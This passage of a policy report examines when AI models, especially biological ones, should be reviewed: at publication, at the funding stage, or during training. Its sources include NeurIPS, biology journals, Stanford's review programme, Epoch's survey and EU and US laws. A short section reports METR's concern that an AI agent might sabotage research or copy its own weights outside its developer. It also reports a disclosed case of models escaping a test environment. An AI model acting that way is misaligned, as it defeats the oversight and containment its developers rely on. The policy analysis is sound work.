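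A model can therefore pass one kind of review and fail the other. Suppose a team builds a model that predicts which mutations help a virus spread between people. The team keeps its test data separate, reports the uncertainty in its results and publishes everything others need to repeat the study. The study would do very well on a validity checklist, but the model would be more worrying than a badly made one because its predictions are accurate.

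A hospital model could have the opposite problem. It might predict which patients will develop a dangerous infection, but be trained on records that include the antibiotics doctors prescribed after diagnosing the infection. The model would look accurate in the paper because it uses information that doctors won't have when they need the prediction. It would fail a careful validity review, but a reviewer looking only for misuse would miss the flaw, which could harm patients if a hospital relied on the model.

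Authors can also get conflicting advice from the two kinds of review. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should restrict risky models but also make weights and other materials accessible so that outsiders can examine their work. Authors with a risky model have to reconcile the two themselves, and controlled access would be one way to do it.

### How biology publishers screen papers

Biology journals have dealt with dangerous papers for longer. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study human flu. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended leaving out details of the methods, but a World Health Organization panel supported full publication.

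The papers were an early test of whether a board without legal power can influence publishers, but accounts of what happened differ. Michael Imperiale, who sat on the US board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not followed its advice. According to the Partnership on AI, the board reversed its recommendation after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice. The Partnership still thought AI researchers should consider creating a similar body, preferably before a disaster forced them to. It added that other countries would need their own.

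After the dispute, the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes several journals, created a Responsible Publications Committee. Papers that raise dual-use concerns get extra reviews and a detailed discussion among experts from different backgrounds. Imperiale said in April 2025 that the society had asked authors to make changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. Changes may always have been enough, or researchers with the most dangerous papers may have submitted them elsewhere.

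Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press compared the screening at the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv to the microbiology society's process. Screeners can escalate a doubtful paper, but Sever said the servers need more resources and "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about".

The data repository Dryad is a closer parallel to publishing a model, because its staff check the data themselves. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad said that curators examine every submission for private or sensitive information. If they decide not to publish something, they refer its authors to repositories with more controlled access. A site that hosts models could do the same, but its staff could not find a dangerous ability just by looking at the files.

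### What AI researchers thought in 2019

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked AI researchers about review before publication. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or another major conference, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. They collected the answers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2.

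Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed (20% strongly, 39% somewhat) that institutions doing machine learning research should practise "pre-publication review". The question defined this as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Someone could agree with that and still oppose letting a conference or an outside board block a paper. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to prioritise it more.

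In the same survey, 84% of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most thought researchers should be encouraged, rather than required, to share their models. Each person was asked about three of seven research products, chosen at random, so each percentage is based on about 225 people at most. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and people in industry.

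Respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. They trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most, ahead of every technology company in the survey. This mildly supports having a scientific body run reviews, though this question was not about reviewing papers.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers answered before NeurIPS introduced impact statements and long before models could help people break into computer systems. Many people now in the field had not yet published at a major conference at that time.

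### Who is qualified to review

Reviewers of AI papers are usually experts in AI and may know little about weapons, crime or public health. Most also have too much to review already, and the Partnership on AI points out that researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. It suggests a shared database of experts, including people outside AI, who could advise any conference, journal or research group. Some might need payment, since reviewing is not part of everyone's job.

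NeurIPS has shown that a conference can find people willing to do ethics reviews. In 2023, 396 ethics reviewers responded to its call, and 76 volunteered for late or urgent cases. But expertise in bias or privacy, the areas that reviewers flagged most often, is of little use for judging a model that designs viruses, so a venue that receives papers on such models would also need to recruit biosecurity specialists.

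Better reviewers would still have limited material to review. Authors at NeurIPS can upload code and data in a single file of up to 100 megabytes, and reviewers don't have to look at it. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 would need about 248 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format. Reviewers therefore mostly judge a description of the model. They could ask for the results of the tests that Bloomfield and colleagues want, but a conference with more than 13,000 submissions can't realistically run those tests itself. The Partnership on AI also warns that review can create a false sense of security if authors and readers assume it has found every serious risk.

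### When authors go elsewhere

Researchers who dislike one venue's rules can submit their paper to another or publish it themselves. The Partnership on AI replies that they still have strong reasons to want a paper at a respected venue, since jobs, tenure and grants depend on it. A rule at a few leading venues could therefore influence many people. It would have less influence on companies that don't need academic credit and on anyone who has decided to leave academia.

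Venues could reduce the incentive to shop around by adopting similar rules. AI conferences have begun to do this, and the language-research checklist drew partly on NeurIPS's. However, a paper refused by one venue can still appear at another that asks similar questions, unless the two share information about it. Sharing would conflict with the confidentiality that NeurIPS promises to authors. At the National Academies workshop, Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University suggested changing what researchers want instead. If they learned to weigh risks and benefits early, fewer would look for a way around the rules.

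### When the weights are already public

The most serious objection to reviewing open models this way is that people may have downloaded the weights long before anyone reviews the paper. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before and during review. If authors broke its code of ethics, NeurIPS can revoke their paper's publication status, but the model stays public.

Supporters can reply that reviews influence authors before they submit, because a team that expects a question about safeguards may think about them before posting anything. This is plausible, but many authors answer "not applicable", so there is little reason to expect a large effect. A conference could strengthen the incentive by rejecting papers on high-risk models whose authors posted the weights without safeguards, though it would first have to define high risk.

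Late review can still be useful when authors have not yet released everything. A reviewer who sees the paper before the weights are public could recommend controlled access or further tests. Imperiale considers publication too late a stage to rely on, but he supports several layers of imperfect checks, so that one may catch what another misses. The Partnership on AI also wanted research teams to deal with most risks before submission, so that conferences and journals would rarely have to withhold a paper.

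## The case for review before a model is built

Some researchers want the strictest review to happen before a model is built. Reviewers can then influence what the model learns, how the team will share it, and whether the team builds it at all. Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have described how such a review could work for biological models. They would keep later tests and safeguards, but they think these come too late to be enough on their own.

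### What reviewers can change at the start

A team can leave hazardous material out of the training data only before it trains the model. This takes little work, since the team just has to identify the material and remove it. The team also has to plan ahead for another precaution, likelihood suppression, which penalises the model during training for learning harmful sequences. Once the model exists, the team must either alter its abilities or control who can use them, and both take more work.

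Early review also helps teams budget. If a team knows at the start that its model will need outside testing or a controlled hosting service, it can ask for the money in its grant application. By the end of the project, the grant has probably been spent. Hanke and colleagues therefore think early review is fairer to developers than strict requirements at publication.

By the end of a project, academics and companies are both under pressure to publish quickly. Years of work may be at stake if a danger is found then, whereas a team whose funder raises it at the proposal stage loses only the time it spent writing the proposal.

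Michael Imperiale called the publication stage "way too late" at the National Academies workshop and wanted scientists to learn to recognise security concerns before they begin their research. He said researchers are experts in their own work and optimistic about its value, but often unaware of the risks. Like most biologists, he had not known about the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until he joined the US advisory board. Richard Sever, who spoke about preprint servers, and Valda Vinson of *Science* agreed that risk assessment should start before anyone submits a paper. They had some interest in saying so, since their own organisations would otherwise have to do more of the checking, but they also know from experience how little a publisher can do by then.

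In laboratory biology, university biosafety committees and funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already review proposals for certain dangerous experiments before the work starts. In the 2011 dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, review came later. By the time the advisory board recommended leaving out details, researchers had already made the altered viruses and sent the manuscripts to journals.

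### Collingridge's dilemma

Early review is difficult because nobody can test a model that hasn't been built. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that people have the most control over a technology when they know the least about it. Trump and colleagues used the dilemma to argue for embargoes.

As a planned protein model moves toward release, its effects become easier to study but harder to control. Before training, a funder can keep a dataset out of the model by adding a sentence to the grant agreement, but it has to guess how much difference the data would make. After training, evaluators can measure what the model does, but removing an ability is harder than never teaching it. After an open release, anyone can study the model, but the developer can no longer recall it.

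Supporters of early review would rather act on a guess while they still have control than wait for a measurement they may be unable to use. Their case is stronger when the guess is good. For example, a team that sets out to predict how a virus evades immunity has already told reviewers what its model will do if the project succeeds. Reviewers can also examine the planned training data, which exists or has at least been described before the model is built.

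A review before a model is built can leave some decisions for later. Hanke and colleagues suggest that it could end in an if-then commitment. The team might agree, for instance, to offer its model only to approved users if later tests show that the model can predict viable virus variants unlike those in its training data. The team has little to lose by agreeing at that early stage, and it can apply the commitment once it has evidence.

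### The five components of a review

Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing only some biological models, because most pose no substantial risk and the researchers don't want to delay them. A model would need a review if the team can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or plans to train it on sensitive biological data. Capabilities of concern are those that could make a pandemic worse or get around existing protections, for example by redesigning a dangerous protein so that DNA-screening software no longer recognises it.

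At a university, the scientist leading the project would flag it for review, and an institutional review board would help. Funders could also trigger a review when they read the grant application. A company would need an ethics board and its own guidelines.

The second component is a review of risk. The risk score goes up if the model is likely to have several capabilities of concern, if those capabilities are severe or would work across many pathogens, or if someone could easily add a dangerous ability by fine-tuning. Reviewers would ask whether the model is likely to outperform existing open models, and they should assume that the team will meet its goals. Data that only the team has can also raise the score, because other people can't use it to build the same thing. Plans for open release raise the score, and planned safeguards lower it.

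Reviewers would assess benefits separately. This review is harder to design because researchers have done little work on measuring the benefits of biology research. Hanke and colleagues would adapt a method that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2025 for laboratory studies. Reviewers would judge whether a project would improve vaccines, treatments, diagnosis or disease monitoring, how soon, and by how much compared with existing methods. Hanke and colleagues would expect the team to name a clear, near-term public health use. Reviewers would also consider whether a safer project could bring similar benefits.

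Reviewers then combine the two scores with their written judgements into an overall assessment. The framework has no formula for this step, and Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to develop the scores and decision thresholds.

The last component, if the risk is substantial, is a set of precautions proportionate to it. The team could filter the data, keep the weights or code private, leave hazardous details out of the paper, or let people use the model only in a trusted research environment. As a last resort, reviewers could recommend that nobody build the model, but only if it would greatly help misuse and offer few benefits, and no precaution would be adequate.

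### Biosecurity Data Levels

The trigger for sensitive data requires a way to decide which data are sensitive. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The name resembles the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two systems have no other connection.

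| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs of who uses the data and limits on bulk downloads |
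| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users must also prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users also need approval for the particular use, and work in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse illness or evade immunity better than known natural strains | As for BDL-3, with screening beforehand and further security such as facial recognition |

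The access rules would apply only to newly created data, and would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would classify it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board or some of its members would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment. The board would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

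Scientists could appeal a decision to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included this because of experience with human genetic data, where NIH committees can take months to answer access requests. Some scientists have complained that the decisions look arbitrary, and they have little or no way to challenge them. A deadline and an appeal would also make it harder for officials to block a line of research they dislike.

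Controls on data could make it safer to publish models. If the data needed to fine-tune a model for harm is hard to get, a developer has less reason to withhold the weights. However, the proposal would leave existing viral sequences public, and people can fine-tune models on those. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that the most dangerous abilities depend on laboratory measurements of what a virus does, as well as on its genetic sequence. They point out that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models can learn enough that way, the levels will need revision.

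Early review relies on judging what is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that some of its proponents criticise. Bloomfield and colleagues fault US laboratory policy for asking scientists this question because it is vague and people answer it differently. Yet they define four of their own levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to let a model learn, and Hanke and colleagues use a similar test for capabilities. Moritz Hanke and Jaspreet Pannu worked on both papers. For data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the board replace the general definitions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Doing the same for the capabilities of an unbuilt model would be much harder.

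### Two invented proposals

Suppose a chemistry group applies for a grant to build a model that finds enzymes for breaking down plastic. It plans to train the model on enzymes from bacteria and fungi and measurements of their heat tolerance. Nobody would expect this model to have a capability of concern, and all the data are BDL-0. The project meets neither criterion, so it goes ahead without a review.

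Now suppose the group decides to train on a large public database of proteins to get better results. Such databases can contain many viral proteins, as ESM3's training data did before EvolutionaryScale filtered them. Proteins from viruses that infect animals or plants could put the data in BDL-1, and the enzyme project would then need a review even though its purpose had not changed. Hanke and colleagues expect reviews to affect only a small fraction of biological models, but this criterion could catch many general protein models unless their developers filter the data first. Filtering would be easy for an enzyme project, but it might remove the data that a project on animal vaccines needs.

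In the other proposal, a virology group wants to predict which changes would help a coronavirus escape human antibodies, so that vaccine makers can prepare. The group would use public viral sequences and its own new measurements of how well antibodies attach to altered viral proteins. It plans to post the model's weights. The project meets both criteria because escaping immunity is a capability of concern and the measurements could belong in BDL-4.

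The risk reviewers find that the model is designed to have the worrying ability and will probably have it if the project succeeds. The group's private data could make the model better than any open one, but it would work for only one family of viruses. The reviewers give it a risk score of 4 out of 5.

The benefit reviewers also give it a score of 4. Vaccine makers could use the predictions within a year or two, and the group has a partner ready to test them. One reviewer asks whether testing variants already in circulation would do nearly as well without such a model. The group replies that those tests can't give vaccine makers warning before a variant appears.

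The scores are equal, so the reviewers have to rely on judgement. They recommend that the group publish a model trained only on the public sequences and keep the full version in a trusted research environment, where vaccine researchers can use it. Dropping the plan to post the full model's weights lowers the risk score to 2. The reviewers also ask the funder to add the cost of hosting to the grant. The group would have found the recommendation much harder to follow if it had come to the reviewers with a finished model and no money left.

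The public version would still need testing before release, because it may predict antibody escape better than the group expected. Reviewers can set the rule for that test before training, even though they can't predict the result.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Nobody has yet tried Hanke and colleagues' framework on real projects, but Stanford University has run a broader review of AI proposals since 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of this Ethics and Society Review in *ESR*. Researchers who win a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI must complete the review before they receive the money. The designers tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford needs no approval from an institutional review board, while nearly all researchers want grants.

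Along with their proposal, applicants submit a statement describing its risks to society and what they will do about them. The institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends the ethics panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective. Members have come from departments including medicine, history and computer science. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, meet to discuss the most difficult cases, and send comments to the researchers. If the panel has serious concerns, the researchers must respond before it makes its recommendation. The institute makes the final decision.

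In the first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on ten of the smaller ones, three of which went through several rounds. It eventually supported all 41. That could mean the researchers fixed the problems, or the panel was reluctant to stop anyone. Bernstein and colleagues say they see rejection as a last resort.

One project aimed to detect stress in people at work. The researchers recognised that employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance, but at first they promised only in general terms to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for more, they explained how they would protect their data but didn't address what might happen after the technology left the laboratory. The panel approved the project once the researchers agreed to explain the importance of its privacy features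 in all their papers. This might influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from leaving those features out.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the smaller grants, and 23 of the 35 replied. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, though Michael Bernstein told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that he had expected complaints about red tape. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. With so few replies, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few of them had applied to the programme partly because of the review. The survey is fairly good evidence that researchers will tolerate a review tied to their funding, but it can't show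 whether their projects became safer.

By November 2024 the programme had grown to cover more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, as Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias, at 80%.

One of these projects, which aimed to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, resembled the nerve-agent example that Sean Ekins described. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised from an example in the instructions that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more. The researchers then asked federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists for advice. They concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned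 to the panel, which began developing its own. Through the review, the researchers recognised at the proposal stage a danger that Ekins's team had demonstrated with a model they had already built, though the panel had no ready solution.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that such reviews take time and expertise. It suggests that the National Science Foundation add one or two people to its existing grant panels, which may be quicker than creating a separate process.

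### Other funders

The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed the ethics of research proposals on a much larger scale. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, about 5% of proposals for individual fellowships needed an ethics check. The rate was about twice as high for training networks and for European Research Council grants, which fund riskier research. These figures cover all ethical issues in all fields, but they suggest that a large funder can sort proposals and look more closely at a small share of them. The study provides no evidence on whether the different procedures led to different outcomes.

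In its *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) asks funders of biology research to pledge publicly to review proposals for biosafety and biosecurity before paying for them, check on the research afterwards, write a plan for doing this, put someone in charge and share what they learn. The compact suggests including computer-based research that could become dangerous when someone turns a digital design into a physical organism. It also suggests that grant agreements require scientists to report changes that create new risks, and let the funder suspend or end a grant after a major violation. Such an agreement would require the enzyme group that changed its training data to report the change.

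The compact began in June 2024 with three funders, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, and NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* page still listed only those three in August 2026. The tools for carrying out the pledge cover less than the pledge itself. In 2025 NTI published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, which covers research on infectious agents and toxins. It describes a quick screening, followed by a detailed assessment of proposals that could cause large-scale harm. Hanke and colleagues say it did not yet apply to computer-based work, so a funder that wanted to review an AI model would have to design much of the process itself.

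### Why general models are harder to review in advance

Hanke and colleagues limit their framework to biological models because developers often build such models for one purpose. EVEScape, for example, was built to predict which mutations will help a virus evade the immune system, so a reviewer could have recognised that ability from the proposal. General-purpose models can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody intended, such as helping someone come up with ideas for biological weapons, and a reviewer could not recognise these from a proposal to build a better chatbot.

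Biological foundation models such as Evo 2 fall between models built for a single purpose and general-purpose language models. Their developers want them to be useful for many tasks, including some the developers haven't thought of yet. The training data are therefore a better guide to what these models can do than their stated purpose is. For example, leaving certain viruses out of the data makes a model worse at tasks involving those viruses. A general-purpose language model learns from a large share of the public internet, so its developers would find it much harder to say which documents taught it which abilities.

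Early review also suits the academics who build most biological models, because funders already read their plans when they apply for grants. A large AI company can pay for tests but doesn't need a funder's permission to start training.

### Dangers during training and internal use

The argument for acting early is different for general models, because a powerful one could endanger the public while it is still inside the company. For this reason METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, objects to policies that concentrate on testing before public release. Such testing suits products like cars and toys, where the danger is mainly to the customer.

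Criminals or governments could steal a model's weights and use it without its safeguards. Employees could also misuse it, and an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, might pursue goals its developers did not intend. METR thinks such an agent could try to sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company, perhaps even during training. A test just before release could not prevent harm that had already happened.

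METR also believes that training a model is harder to reverse than releasing it through an API. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but somebody could steal the weights as long as they exist.

When METR made this argument, it was largely hypothetical. OpenAI provided a concrete example in July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The danger arose during testing, which is supposed to reveal danger before release, so it is difficult to treat an unreleased model as harmless.

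The incident is weaker evidence for reviewing models before training. The models already existed, and better isolation and monitoring might have contained them without anyone questioning the decision to build them. A review at the planning stage would have helped if it had required those protections, but the reviewers would have had to foresee how capable the models would become.

METR recommends that developers try to forecast what a model will be able to do, and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It also recommends that they test for dangerous abilities during development, at the latest before many employees start using the model. It says they should protect the weights, monitor internal use, publish their policies and give whistleblowers stronger protection. METR still considers testing before release necessary.

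Very little of this applies to a small university model that predicts protein shapes. Such a model won't escape its developers' control, and the team has little reason to guard weights it intends to publish. For academic developers, the case for early review rests mainly on data, money and the difficulty of changing plans later.

### Where early review could fail

Hanke and colleagues expect reviewers to disagree about what a planned model will be able to do. Experts already interpret "reasonably anticipated" differently in laboratory research, and a model's abilities are even harder to predict. They suggest giving reviewers training and standard examples, and having at least two people assess each case independently. They also propose an anonymised register of decisions, which would show if similar projects had received very different scores, so that the criteria could be changed.

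Reviews also depend on scientists reporting their own projects. A lead researcher who expects a review to cost money or endanger a grant might not report the project, and Imperiale's remarks suggest that others wouldn't notice the risk. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* notes that applicants have little incentive to mention harm when funders ask mostly about public benefit. At Stanford, some researchers named a risk in their statements and then argued that it was unlikely, so the programme began requiring them to explain what they would do about it. The trigger for sensitive data would help because a funder can check a list of datasets more easily than it can judge a researcher's expectations.

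Funders may not be able to do much more than that. At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase shared Girish Patangay's doubts about them, saying that government funders might lack the expertise or motivation to act as gatekeepers, and would look to research institutions for guidance. But Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad warned against making researchers responsible for creating and running a controlled-access system. Both warnings are reasonable, and together they leave few candidates to act as gatekeepers.

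A good reviewer would need to understand AI, biosecurity and national security. Hanke and colleagues say that very few people understand all three, and that some of the relevant intelligence is secret. If universities gave the work to their existing review boards without adding staff, the boards might do both the new work and their current work badly. At companies, reviewers may also put commercial interests ahead of delaying a project.

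If reviews are compulsory but slow or inconsistent, researchers may move their work to institutions or countries with weaker rules. Patangay pointed out that digital research is easier to move than a laboratory. Such moves could increase the total risk, because the same people would build the same models with less supervision. To prevent this, Bloomfield and colleagues would have every country with major biology laboratories adopt similar rules for data, though they expect agreement to be difficult. Hanke and colleagues would start with voluntary reviews, which give nobody a reason to leave but also let the least careful teams opt out. They would make review compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic, but only after trials had shown that it was practical and useful.

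## How much oversight academic model development has

The case for new reviews is strongest if academics now build and publish models with almost no supervision. Hanke and colleagues say this is true in biology, where universities and companies have no legally binding requirements or standard framework for preventing misuse. The largest study of what developers do in practice is a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

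### A survey of 1,196 biological models

Epoch looked at models released since September 2024 for tasks such as designing proteins, finding drugs and predicting the traits of pathogens. It also included the leading general-purpose language models. Sentinel Bio, one of the three funders in the NTI compact, paid for the work.

Epoch's researchers searched academic databases and preprint servers and found about 34,000 papers that might describe a relevant model. They used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest, such as training data and any safeguards against misuse. A person then reviewed 72 "notable" models, which had many citations, came from prominent groups or otherwise stood out. Staff also checked every entry that listed a safeguard.

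Universities built "the vast majority" of the models, according to Epoch, which gives no exact share in its text and had developer information for only about 72% of them. Companies were far more prominent among the notable models. Epoch also knows little about the tools that drug companies keep private.

Developers shared the code for running 58% of the models, the training data for 46%, the training code for 28%, and the weights for about 23%. The true share with open weights may be higher, because Epoch recorded open weights only when a paper explicitly mentioned them.

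Only 1.4% of models outside the leading language models (about 17) had a documented safeguard, compared with 95% of the leading language models. Of all models, only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release and 2.3% had tests for dangerous abilities, and most of these were language models. Evo 2 was one of the few biology-specific models whose developers had done such checks. Epoch AI had earlier found safeguards on fewer than 3% of models, though they were more common on the most capable ones.

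### What counted as a safeguard

Epoch counted a safeguard only if the developers had taken a concrete step against misuse, such as removing dangerous viruses from the training data, blocking harmful outputs, or limiting who could use the model. Ordinary data cleaning did not count, nor did a statement that the authors had considered the risks and thought the benefits were greater. Epoch did not judge whether the safeguards worked.

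The survey probably misses some precautions, since a team may have consulted a biosecurity expert without mentioning it in the paper. The software may also have overlooked safeguards that were mentioned, and Epoch's manual checks would catch those omissions only among the 72 notable models. The checks would catch safeguards recorded by mistake for any model.

The 1.4% figure doesn't measure how many models were reviewed, since a funder could have reviewed a project and decided the model needed no safeguards. It also includes biological models from companies, so it is not evidence that universities are less careful than businesses.

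### How many models need one

Most of these models probably need no safeguard. Participants at the National Academies workshop thought that most computer-based biology research was of low concern and only a small portion was clearly dangerous. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify that portion.

Assessors catalogued more than 1,100 AI tools for biology and picked 57 of the most advanced for closer review. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains that they considered which of a tool's abilities would help someone misuse it, and how mature and available the tool was. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were rated "Red", or high concern. Several of these can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber" and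 needed a case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action.

The assessors chose the most advanced tools, so the share of risky ones among all 1,100 is probably much smaller than among those they assessed. A rule requiring safeguards on every biological model would mostly waste people's time.

The index contains more worrying evidence than the 1.4%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools in the most dangerous group (61.5%) were fully open source. The assessment took availability into account, so open tools may have been more likely to end up in that group. But the assessors found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get. We would expect a correlation if developers or their institutions were routinely holding back the riskier tools.

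These ratings help decide which tools deserve a closer look. A Red rating doesn't prove that anyone could do harm with the tool, and 57 tools is a small sample.

### University ethics boards and biosecurity policy

The virology group from the earlier example wanted to predict how a coronavirus could escape human antibodies. Several existing rules look as if they might stop the group from posting the full model's weights if it skipped the voluntary review.

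The group's institutional review board would probably never see the model. In the United States, these boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which covers research on human subjects. Broadly, those are living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. Training a model on viral sequences involves no human subjects. If the group also took blood from volunteers to measure their antibodies, the board would review that part of the project, but mainly to protect the volunteers.

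Even when an institutional review board reviews a project, under the Common Rule it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility, and these include what others might do with the results. The exclusion sensibly keeps a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the policies that the findings might support. But it also rules out considering the main danger of publishing a dual-use model. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review partly to cover such dangers.

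The 2024 US policy on dual-use research comes closer. It requires institutions to review certain laboratory experiments with pathogens, but only recommends that they review computer models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. The virology group could decline the review, or argue that predicting antibody escape is not the same as designing a virus. If the group's laboratory work needed approval, however, the reviewers might learn about the model through that process.

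In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. They had not released a new version when Hanke and colleagues wrote their paper, published in June 2026. The new version could make review of computer models compulsory, keep it voluntary or drop it, so universities have had little reason to set up a permanent review process based on the 2024 policy.

Some institutions do more than the policy requires. Jim Brase told the National Academies workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was extending its existing dual-use reviews to computational research. He said the laboratory did not have the tools or policies to make these decisions in "systematic and consistent and defend-able ways". Most universities would presumably find such decisions harder, because a national laboratory has security staff and long experience with dangerous research.

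UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, issued a statement in 2025 that names AI in pathogen and toxin research as a possible misuse risk. Hanke and colleagues report that the statement encourages researchers and institutions to seek independent advice and oversight, and refers to grant conditions that require them to consider misuse and manage the risk. A British version of the virology group would therefore have a duty to its funder that the American group may not have. The effect of that duty depends on what the funder checks, and Hanke and colleagues found no public information about that.

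National rules also have a limited effect because the work is spread across many countries. Zakaria found that the developers of the 57 advanced tools came from 24 countries.

### European and state AI laws

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has broader coverage, but two exemptions help universities. The first is for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A team that posts weights for anyone to use for any purpose might struggle to meet the "solely" condition. It could instead use the second exemption, which covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are prohibited, high-risk or required to disclose that they use AI.

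The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers who release such a model openly are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption does not apply if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The developers must then test the model and reduce its risks, as they would for a closed model.

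These duties depend partly on how much computing was used to train a model, as do the requirements in California's and New York's new frontier model laws, which Pillsbury (2026) mentions in its summary of US policy. The table compares their thresholds with the computing used to train the biological models for which Epoch had estimates.

| Training computation, in operations | What it corresponds to |
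|---|---|
| 10^17 to 10^24 | Biological models in Epoch AI's survey |
| Above 10^23 | The European Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model, if the model also generates language, or makes images or video from text |
| Above 10^25 | The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| Above 10^26 | California and New York treat a general-purpose model as a frontier model |

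The virology group's model would be outside all of these. Evo 2 and ESM3 both passed 10^23 operations, but they would also be outside because they generate biological sequences instead of language. The state thresholds are a hundred times higher than the largest biological training runs that Epoch found.

California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Some large universities take in more than that, so the computing threshold does more to exclude them than the revenue threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

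For language models, computing power is a fairly good guide to ability. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether the same is true in biology, and warns that thresholds based on computing power may fail to identify high-risk tools. Epoch thinks biological models depend more on the quantity and quality of their data. If so, these thresholds would miss a dangerous model that a university team built with unusual data and modest computing power.

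### The US executive order of June 2026

The newest federal review of AI models concerns computer hacking. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) requires security agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and officials may not use the order to require a licence or approval for releasing a model.

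An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, industry and some of the president's advisers lobbied against it. One of them, the investor David Sacks, said the final order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for routine updates.

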